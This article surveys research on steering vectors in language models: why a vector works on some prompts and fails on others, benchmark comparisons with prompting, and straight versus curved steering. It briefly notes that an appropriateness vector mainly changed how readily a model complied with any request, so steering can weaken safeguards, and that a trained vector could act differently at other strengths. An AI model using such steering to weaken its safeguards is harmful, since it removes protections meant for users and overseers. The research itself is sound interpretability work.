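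## Steering vectors: why the same push works on one prompt and fails on another

A user who asks for 26% formality and gets 12% can only reword the request, but someone who can edit the model's activations can adjust the coefficient of a steering vector. In experiments, the same vector with the same coefficient often works on one prompt and backfires on another. If the linear representation hypothesis held exactly, raising the coefficient would strengthen the concept by a similar amount on every prompt and change nothing else.

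### From one pair of sentences to an average

In 2023, Turner and colleagues made a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL by subtracting the model's activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from its activations on "I talk about weddings constantly". They then added the vector while the model processed the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The continuation changed from "I'm sorry, I can't help you." to one that began "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season".

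Making a vector from two sentences took much less computation than some earlier methods, which needed a separate optimisation for every vector, but it didn't always work. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs of prompts and published the most convincing of three completions for each example. When they used "Love" minus a blank text, instead of "Love" minus "Hate", the model still completed "I hate you because" with insults. Subtracting a similar text probably helps because it cancels whatever the two texts have in common.

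A vector from one pair also contains every accidental difference between the two texts. Later work therefore averages over many pairs:

v = (1/N) · Σ [ a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it) ]

Here a is the activation at a chosen layer, and N is the number of questions. During generation, each activation h at that layer becomes h + λv, where λ is the strength.

To build a vector for short-sightedness, researchers give the model questions such as whether it would choose 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They run each question once with the letter of the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the letter of the other answer, then subtract the second run's activations at the letter from the first's. The short-sighted answer is A in about half the questions and B in the rest, so the difference between the letters should cancel out. About 150 questions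 are enough for a stable vector for most behaviours, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun.

### What more strength does to the text

At low strength, a steering vector can have almost no side effects. With a coefficient of 1, a weddings vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings by 12.5% and barely changed it on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity about as much on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

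With a coefficient of 100, the model still wrote about weddings, but in sentences such as "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore". Turner and colleagues normally kept the coefficient below 15. Even at useful strengths, the cost can be large. They had two models continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, with these results before and after steering:

| Model | Change requested | Success | Perplexity |
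| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | positive to negative | 17.5% → 43.2% | 9.0 → 24.2 |
| LLaMA-3 | positive to negative | 13.8% → 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| OPT | negative to positive | 44.5% → 56.4% | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3 | negative to positive | 41.7% → 66.9% | 6.1 → 15.2 |

Some of the rise in perplexity may come from the abrupt change in sentiment rather than a loss of fluency. A glowing review that suddenly turns hostile is hard to predict even when it is well written.

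*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the wanted effect of steering separately from the damage. It compares two matched answers to the same request, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is how much more likely the model is to produce the positive review than the negative one. Utility is the total probability of the two, since both are valid reviews. The numbers below are invented.

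| Push | Positive review | Negative review | Preference | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 30% | 30% | 1 to 1 | 60% |
| moderate | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 | 55% |
| strong | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 | 11% |

The strong push leaves preference unchanged but moves most of the probability to texts that aren't restaurant reviews. Someone who read only the garbled output might wrongly conclude that the vector no longer favoured the positive side.

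In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the logarithm of preference rose in proportion to steering strength for weak pushes, then levelled off for stronger ones. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the push grew in either direction. Small changes to the model's parameters gave similar curves, so the trade-off between preference and utility isn't specific to steering vectors.

Xu and colleagues explain this with a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. They assume that natural activations lie on or near such a surface and that later layers handle other activations badly. A straight push eventually leaves the surface, which is one reason to try curved steering. Their formula for the logarithm of preference at strength m is

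(αm + β) · D(m) + b, with D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p)

D is the validity of the activation, which falls as the push moves away from the surface. The strength m₀ is where the push comes closest to the surface, and L and p set how fast validity falls. The remaining constants describe the vector's alignment with the concept (α) and the starting preference (β and b). With α and p at 1, L at 4 and the other constants at 0, the formula gives:

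| Strength | Validity | Effect on preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 weakens the effect and cuts validity by more than half. The formula explains over 95% of the variation in the measured curves in most settings. But it has nine adjustable numbers, because m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths. The researchers also assumed the surface and did not measure how far the activations were from it. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the trade-off than for the surface.

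### Prompts that move the wrong way

Average results can hide large differences between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour, on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured, for each question, how far the model's score for the desired answer exceeded its score for the other one. They defined steerability as the slope of this difference against strength. A negative slope means that the vector makes the desired answer less likely.

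Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, meaning that the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way, and for several behaviours this was true of almost half the questions. A random vector would also push about half of them the wrong way, so a vector with this result could be unrelated to the behaviour. But for some behaviours, including the preference for immediate rewards, the questions fell into two separate clusters, which suggests that the direction of the effect varied systematically between questions.

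The answer format explained part of the variation between prompts. The model was easier to steer towards the desired answer when that answer was labelled with one letter rather than the other, and the easier letter differed between behaviours. "Yes" was generally easier than "No". This happened even though the training questions were balanced, so balancing them does not prevent it. In many datasets, the rest of the variation remains unexplained.

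Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour, or the questions about it, than on the model. Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, and they transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem because people mostly want a vector for behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

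### Warning signs in the training data

In a 2025 thesis posted in February 2026, Braun looks for ways to predict which vectors will be reliable, using 36 of these behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat.

One warning sign is that the averaged differences point in different directions. Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points the same way as (3, 0). But each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so it describes neither question well.

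For the six most steerable behaviours, Braun found that the differences mostly pointed in roughly the same direction as the vector. For the six least steerable, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. Behaviours with higher agreement tended to show larger effects and have fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

The other warning sign is overlap between activations with and without the behaviour. Braun places all the activations along the line of the vector and computes

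d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / √(average variance of the two groups)

If the averages are 4 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2. With a standard deviation of 8, it is 0.5, and the groups are hard to tell apart. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. A developer can calculate both measures before steering, and so discard a poor vector without testing it.

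Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt that combined instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers in different ways. For the same behaviour, these prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Better training prompts are therefore unlikely to make a hard-to-steer behaviour steerable, and a vector that works is not necessarily the model's only direction for the concept.

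### A good detector can be a poor guide

In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) found that steering along the direction that best separates the two groups often doesn't help, even though separation along the vector predicts success. They trained three kinds of detector for truthfulness, appropriateness, humour, creativity and quality on four 7-billion-parameter models, steered with each detector's direction, and compared the change in behaviour with the rise in perplexity.

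Logistic regression, which finds the direction that best classifies the examples, was the best detector overall and gave the best steering for humour and creativity. The simple difference of averages steered better for truthfulness and quality. Principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation, was a poor detector but gave the best steering for appropriateness. Better detection clearly improved steering only for truthfulness. After an extensive search, von Rütte and colleagues found a setting that worked for each concept, but no single setting worked for every concept or model. The appropriateness vector mainly changed how readily a model complied with any request, which shows that steering can also weaken safeguards.

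The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering toward it. Suppose that adding a concept to a text changes two coordinates of the activation by 4 and 1 on average. Between texts, the first coordinate also varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 8, and the second with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its average change divided by its variance. The weights are then 4/64, or about 0.06, for the first coordinate and 1/0.25, or 4, for the second.

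The classifier therefore relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the change is small but easy to detect. The classifier's direction is about 75 degrees away from the change the concept makes, so pushing along it mostly misses that change. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng describe this difference between reading and writing directions.

### AxBench: vectors against prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods with ordinary prompting and covers 500 concepts. The researchers steered two sizes of Gemma 2 while the models answered everyday instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

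The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. In the table, detection is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.62 |
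| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

LoRA is a small trained change to the model's parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The linear probe detected concepts as well as any method in the table but steered worst.

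Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and used the best one, so a badly chosen strength doesn't explain why the vectors did worse than prompting. Raising the strength always made the models follow instructions less well. Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the difference of averages scored 0.24 on both.

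Turner and colleagues had found the opposite with OPT, where a prompt meant to reduce toxicity made the text more toxic. But OPT is a base model. Prompting has an obvious advantage in AxBench because the Gemma models tested there are assistants.

Several methods have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to make suitable answers more likely. At one layer of the smaller Gemma model, it scored 0.63, close to prompting's 0.70.

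Xu and colleagues trained vectors to raise preference while keeping both matched answers likely. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, their vectors scored 1.65, as high as the best parameter changes they tested, while the difference of averages scored 1.06. They did not test prompting, and their scores can't be compared with the 1.07 for prompting because the difference of averages scored only 0.32 at the same layer in AxBench.

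Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, the results improved greatly and came close to LoRA's, but LoRA was well behind prompting. Since prompting gained the most from model size, these results give little reason to expect that vectors would beat prompting on today's much larger assistants.

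### Three concepts in two dimensions

None of this explains why a vector that works on average fails on a particular prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes these failures to overlap between concepts. (This is not the group that trained models with web addresses.) The paper keeps the idea that each concept is a straight direction, but drops the idea that independent concepts can all be at right angles to each other.

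Two dimensions have room for only two lines at right angles. Suppose a model has to fit three concepts into them, with their lines 60 degrees apart:

| Concept | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| Formality | (1, 0) |
| Politeness | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Length | (−0.5, 0.87) |

Moving one unit along formality also raises politeness by half a unit and lowers length by half a unit. A different push, (1, −0.58), raises formality by one unit and leaves politeness unchanged, but it lowers length by a full unit. No push changes formality without changing at least one of the others. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, two concepts usually overlap much less than this, but a push can affect far more of them.

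### Axis, normal plane and sensitive sectors

Under this hypothesis, each prompt has its own axis, the line from the model's current activation to one that would express the concept in fluent text. A steering vector is an average over other prompts, so it usually points slightly away from this axis, and the part off the axis may help or hinder steering.

Gao and colleagues summarise the sideways part in two dimensions, which they call the normal plane. One dimension is the part of the target concept at right angles to the axis. The other is the main sideways direction of all the other concepts. The axis can be pictured as running along the length of a cylinder, with the normal plane as its circular cross-section, divided into sectors. In some of these, called sensitive sectors, the target concept outweighs the others and the sideways push makes it appear sooner. In the rest, the other concepts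 outweigh the target, which appears late or not at all.

The axis and the vector determine how large the sideways part is, but not which slices are sensitive, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same shift. In the example, one unit of formality plus one unit of length gives (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is also one unit of politeness. The model can therefore respond in opposite ways to two prompts with the same axis and vector, because different concepts lie behind the shift. These differences average out over many prompts, so researchers can measure a success rate even though they can't predict single outcomes.

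Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. The sideways part therefore seems to make the concept appear at lower strengths, but also to make the text less coherent.

They then compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the axis determined the sensitive sectors, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. This fits the hypothesis, but it shows only that the axis is not enough to predict the outcome, and some other property of the prompt might still predict it.

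For individual prompts, the researchers also mapped how likely the target text became at different points around the axis. They found good and bad slices that stayed in roughly the same place along the pipe. This is weaker evidence, because almost any likelihood that varies smoothly around an axis will be higher on one side than the other.

The axis is also hard to use in practice. Gao and colleagues found it by comparing each prompt with a version that asked for the concept in words, and a user who can get the concept by asking has little need for a steering vector.

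### Bent concepts or crowded ones

Braun and Gao et al. disagree about why steering is unreliable. Braun argues that the model represents many behaviours nonlinearly, so a single straight vector is too simple to follow them and a more flexible method might fix the problem. Gao et al. argue that the model represents concepts as straight directions that are crowded together, so some uncertainty remains however carefully someone builds the vector. They also doubt that separation along the vector reliably predicts steering success, citing a 2025 study by Bas and Novak that found no consistent link.

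The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Braun mainly compares behaviours, while Gao and colleagues compare prompts for the same concept. When the training differences point in similar directions, different prompts have nearly the same axis, so one vector can lie close to all of them. It then matters less which slice its small sideways part falls into. Braun's first measure should therefore predict reliability even if the cylindrical picture is right.

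The evidence also comes from different tasks. Braun scores answer letters and yes-or-no answers, where the format affects steering, while Gao and colleagues have a language model judge open-ended text. A useful next experiment would be to calculate Braun's measures for the 100 concepts. If failures almost disappeared for concepts with high agreement, developers could avoid the other concepts. If many failures remained, they would have to check each steered output, even with a vector that does well on average.

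## One direction with four effects: whether a direction has a fixed meaning

Braun and Gao et al. disagree about why steering fails on some prompts, but both treat a steering vector as a push towards one particular concept. John Hewitt of Columbia University questions this view in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, with the task depending only on the steering strength. People who tune a coefficient by trial and error assume instead that a larger value produces more of the same effect.

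### Four tasks at four strengths

Hewitt finds vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a vector to lower a loss, instead of subtracting one average from another. A loss of the kind Hewitt uses has the general form

loss = −log P(desired answer) + β · KL(steered, unsteered)

The first term falls as the desired answer becomes more likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the steered output distribution has moved from the unsteered one, and β sets the weight of this penalty. If two words start out equally likely, moving them to 60% and 40% gives a KL of 0.02, while moving them to 90% and 10% gives 0.37. The penalty discourages vectors that achieve their effect by degrading the text.

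One of the four tasks is negative sentiment. For example, when the prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model should write something that another language model judges negative. The same direction is used at four strengths, and at each strength it steers for only one task.

A stronger push along Hewitt's direction produces a different behaviour that someone had asked for, rather than the garbled text that strong pushes usually cause. This contradicts intensity as scaling, the half of the linear representation hypothesis that says a longer vector means more of the same concept.

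A toy network shows one way this could happen. Suppose a push of strength s reaches six neurons with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each neuron outputs zero until s passes its threshold t, and s − t after that. The next layer computes effect A from the first three neurons:

A = n₀ − 2n₁ + n₂

Effects B, C and D use the same weights, each starting one neuron further along.

| Strength | A | B | C | D |
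| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Up to a strength of 1, doubling the push doubles effect A, as the hypothesis predicts. Beyond that, effect A fades and effect B replaces it. A real model has thousands of neurons in each layer, and they respond at many different points along any given line, so gradient descent could combine them to give one direction four effects.

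### Two vectors with an unrelated sum

Hewitt's second experiment tests the other half of the hypothesis, that adding vectors combines their effects. It adds two vectors that each steer well for a different task. The sum steers for an unrelated third task, rather than for both original tasks as the hypothesis predicts.

Three neurons are enough to reproduce this. Let the first vector be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), and let the neurons compute A = max(0, x − y), B = max(0, y − x) and C = max(0, x + y − 1).

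| Vector added | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum cancels out in A and B. Of the three pushes, only the sum is large enough to pass C's threshold, so testing each vector separately would not reveal C.

Combining ordinary steering vectors for several concepts is known to be hard, and Hewitt cites two earlier papers on the problem. Those papers also offer ways to improve combined steering, so adding the vectors is at least a workable starting point in some cases.

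### Is an optimised vector a fair test?

An obvious objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent will find odd directions if someone optimizes for them, and the linear representation hypothesis is meant to describe the features a network has learned, not every direction in its activation space.

Hewitt sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object, and it isn't clear that sparse autoencoders find the model's own features either. Vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and damage quality less. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exist, but thinks anyone who considers the distinction important should provide one and show that it excludes these counterexamples.

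Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support to Hewitt's doubts about the alternatives. Shukla built steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, then broke each vector down into sparse autoencoder features. If a concept's vector encoded that concept, the matching feature should be among the vector's largest components. It was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder may partly explain this result, since autoencoder features were also poor at detecting concepts in AxBench.

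Hewitt deliberately built a direction with four effects, which shows that such directions exist but is little evidence of how often a vector made in the ordinary way will change its meaning by accident. Turner and colleagues' weddings vector, for example, still steered the model toward weddings even at a coefficient of 100.

Hewitt's experiments leave less room for doubt than earlier counterexamples because they use common language models and common steering goals. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, an older design, stored positions in nested layers like an onion when trained to repeat sequences, but those networks are very different from large language models. Another earlier counterexample, the circle of weekdays, is a richer shape than a single line, but a linear probe can still read it.

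These results challenge the practice of treating linearity as dependable enough to build interpretability and safety work on. That practice assumes something between the weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. As Hewitt says, the results don't refute the weak version, that some features are linear directions. But a single well-made counterexample counts against the practice, because a developer normally can't know in advance whether a given vector is one of the linear ones.

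### Neurons that keep adding the same word

The best evidence that directions can have stable meanings comes from single neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the running sum that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire and often found unrelated inputs, so Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron adds when it fires. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less,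 but it could still contribute different concepts in different passages.

These fixed vectors also work as steering vectors. When the researchers chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added, the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, without needing labelled examples. This suggests that a direction the network already uses can keep its meaning when a person adds it, at least at the strengths tested.

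Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting the poles separately is sensible, but it partly supports Hewitt's position, because a neuron with a different job at each pole has a direction whose meaning changes when the coefficient changes sign.

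The figures also depend on how strongly a neuron must fire to be counted. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neuron activations in another Qwen model and set the weakest 92.2% of them to zero on each pass. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The strong activations had most of the influence and were also the easiest to describe, though the paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

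inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that those sparsity figures come from one model. In a test of 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, so the number it needed for each token was about twenty times as high. An individual neuron may well be readable while the computation as a whole gets harder to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do find that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so switching to autoencoders wouldn't obviously help.

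### Directions tied to words

Anthropic researchers found another set of orderly directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, and described them in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change to an activation h at one layer changes the final activation, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

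J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a grid of numbers that converts a small push at the chosen layer into its average effect at the end of the network. Multiplying a word's output vector by J gives the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. If a push raises the score for "rugby" by 0.9 in a passage about sport and by 0.1 in one about tax (invented numbers), the average is 0.5. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to produce the word from effects specific to one passage.

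To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers measured how much of each of two words' directions an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The table shows some results for Claude from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

| Swap | What the model had to do | Before | After |
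| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "spider" to "ant" | Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | 8 | 6 |
| "France" to "China" | Name the capital | Paris | Beijing |
| "France" to "China" | Name the continent | Europe | Asia |
| "Spanish" to "French" | Name an author who wrote in the passage's language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| "Spanish" to "French" | Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |

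The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the swap changed an intermediate step. The "France" swap also changed the answers about language and currency. The same edit worked correctly for four different questions, as it should if the direction has a fixed meaning.

In the last row, the model went on writing fluent Spanish, apparently because continuing a passage doesn't depend on the "Spanish" direction. The direction may mean the same thing throughout, but only some of the model's computations use it. Someone who wanted French output would have seen no effect, even though the direction they chose was correctly labelled.

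Word directions also suit some concepts better than others. The basic J-lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built a steering vector for each behaviour from a few related words, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for complex ones that a few words can't capture. This was one person's test on a laptop, but it fits the earlier doubt about whether a trait like honesty has a direction of its own.

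In October, Anthropic described a lens improved to deal with positions in the text that gave very noisy estimates and spoiled the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, estimates the effect of a push separately for each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor estimates. So even for these directions, the effect of a push is clearer from some starting points than from others.

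### Small pushes and large ones

A direction with four effects and a neuron that always adds "John" can exist in the same model. The neuron studies describe what a network does on ordinary text, at activation strengths that training produced, while Hewitt's experiments show how the later layers can respond to a designed intervention.

The J-lens measures a slope, the effect of a very small change. In the toy network, only effect A responds when the strength is near zero, so the lens would label the direction "A". The label would be correct up to a strength of 1 and wrong from 2 onwards. The swaps make larger changes, but they insert "Rugby" at the strength "Soccer" already had, so the later layers probably receive input similar to what they received in training.

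The two lines of evidence also come from different samples of directions. Researchers can check a good part of a model's neurons and vocabulary tokens because there are a limited number of them. The number of possible directions is unlimited, and gradient descent can search among them for one that does four unusual things. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the running sum needs compression much more than the neurons do. If so, we should expect little superposition in the neurons and much more in the running sum, where steering vectors act.

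This reconciliation is plausible but needs a direct test. Researchers could take neuron outputs, word directions and ordinary averaged differences, gradually increase the strength of each, and record every task on which behaviour changes. If these directions kept one meaning for as long as the text stayed fluent, this would begin to give "natural" the precise definition Hewitt asks for. If many changed meaning, the problem would extend well beyond specially trained vectors.

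### Choosing a strength by trial

Until then, a result at one strength is evidence only about that strength. In the toy network, someone who tested only strengths 1 and 3 would see A and C but miss B at 2. Someone who finds a coefficient of 4 too strong and settles on 2 should therefore test 2 from scratch, on a range of prompts because the effect also varies between them. The sum of two vectors also needs its own test, even if both have passed separately.

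The test also has to cover more than the target behaviour. A formality score would show that formality had dropped at a higher strength, but not that the model had started doing something else. Reading whole outputs, or scoring them on several unrelated tasks, would reveal this. Hewitt similarly concludes that people should expect a network to respond to any intervention in complex ways and should put their effort into strong evaluations.

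Based on the neuron and J-lens results, a sensible first step is to measure how far natural activations extend along a direction when the concept is present, and to start steering within that range. This doesn't guarantee the right effect, but it stays closer to the conditions in which researchers have seen directions retain their meaning. The precaution matters most for a vector that someone else trained, since Hewitt's method could in principle produce one that works well at the advertised strength but does something quite different at another.

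## From Monday to Friday: straight and curved paths through the space

If the natural activations for a concept lie on a curve, even a moderate push in a straight line moves the model's activations off that curve. The days of the week lie roughly on a circle, for the same reason the months do. In 2026, several groups used the days to compare steering in a straight line with steering along a curve.

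### Halfway between Monday and Thursday

Suppose the seven days sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away and the furthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away, so this point isn't close to any day. The midpoint of the shorter arc between Monday and Thursday is (0.22, 0.97), which is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday.

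To turn these points into an output distribution, let each day's score be five times the dot product of the activation with that day's point. Let an unrelated word, "the", have a score of 2 everywhere. Softmax then gives:

| Activation | Monday or Thursday | Tuesday or Wednesday | Other days | "the" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday's point | 74% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Middle of the straight line | 15% | 33% | 8% | 44% |
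| Middle of the arc | 3% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

On the straight line, "the" becomes the most likely word, although its score never changes, because all the days of the week have low scores near the centre. "Paris" became more likely in much the same way in the three-word model.

### Two curves for the same seven days

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32 from which it predicts the answer. By that layer the model has probably finished the sum, so an edit there changes the answer without relying on how the model adds. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer to get one point per day, then fitted a smooth closed curve through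 the seven points.

They fitted another curve to the output distributions, each of which lists the probabilities of the seven days and of everything else combined. The distance between two distributions p and q was

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

where √p takes the square root of every probability and ‖ ‖ is ordinary length. When there are two possible answers, moving one of them from 1% to 11% counts as more than twice as large a change as moving it from 50% to 60%. The output distributions also form a loop. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

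The two ways of steering from one day to another are:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t) · h₀ + t · h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t) · u₀ + t · u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the starting day and the target day, and t runs from 0 to 1. For the curved path, u₀ and u₁ are positions along the curve, such as angles on a circle, and s converts a position into an activation. The straight path adds a fraction t of the steering vector h₁ − h₀. Both paths end at the same day, so the curve should matter mainly to someone who wants to stop partway or move in small steps.

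### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve, and how far the steered outputs departed from the model's natural ones. To measure that departure, the researchers took 50 points on each path, calculated −log Σ√(p_i q_i) between the output p at each point and the nearest distribution q on the output curve, and added up the results.

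| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved | Departure, straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight-line distance can mislead when a curve folds back on itself. The clearest example is a small video model that the same researchers trained to predict a car's movement in a valley. The far wall and the goal are at opposite ends of the valley, but their activations are close together. Straight-line distance between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distance along the output curve, and steering in a straight line produced a blurred car that jumped to its destination.

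On average, straight steering departed from natural output 2.8 times as much as curved steering. For weekdays, both departures were small. The straight line's total of 0.93 over 50 points corresponds to a typical overlap with natural output, Σ√(p_i q_i), of about 98%, compared with over 99% on the curve. For ages, the overlap was about 76% on the straight line and 90% on the curve.

These averages don't show what happens near the middle of a path. Under straight steering, probability often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single day, as "the" was in the example. Under curved steering, probability moved through the neighbouring days in order.

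The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. If the curve in activation space were irrelevant to the output, there would be no reason for the search to bend towards it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Months and letters gave similar results. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

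This is good evidence that the curve affects the output, but weaker evidence that curved steering is better. The straight method replaced the whole activation with an average, while the curved method replaced only 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Keeping the rest may account for some of the curved method's advantage.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) reran both methods within the same 64 dimensions, on the instruction-tuned version of the model. For weekdays, the departures were almost identical, 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line. But neither method steered well there, since a weekday was the most likely token at only about 4 or 5% of the points. On months and ages, where both paths always ended with the right answer ranked first, the curve departed slightly more than the straight line. The two groups'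 scores aren't on the same scale, and it isn't clear why the curve's advantage disappeared.

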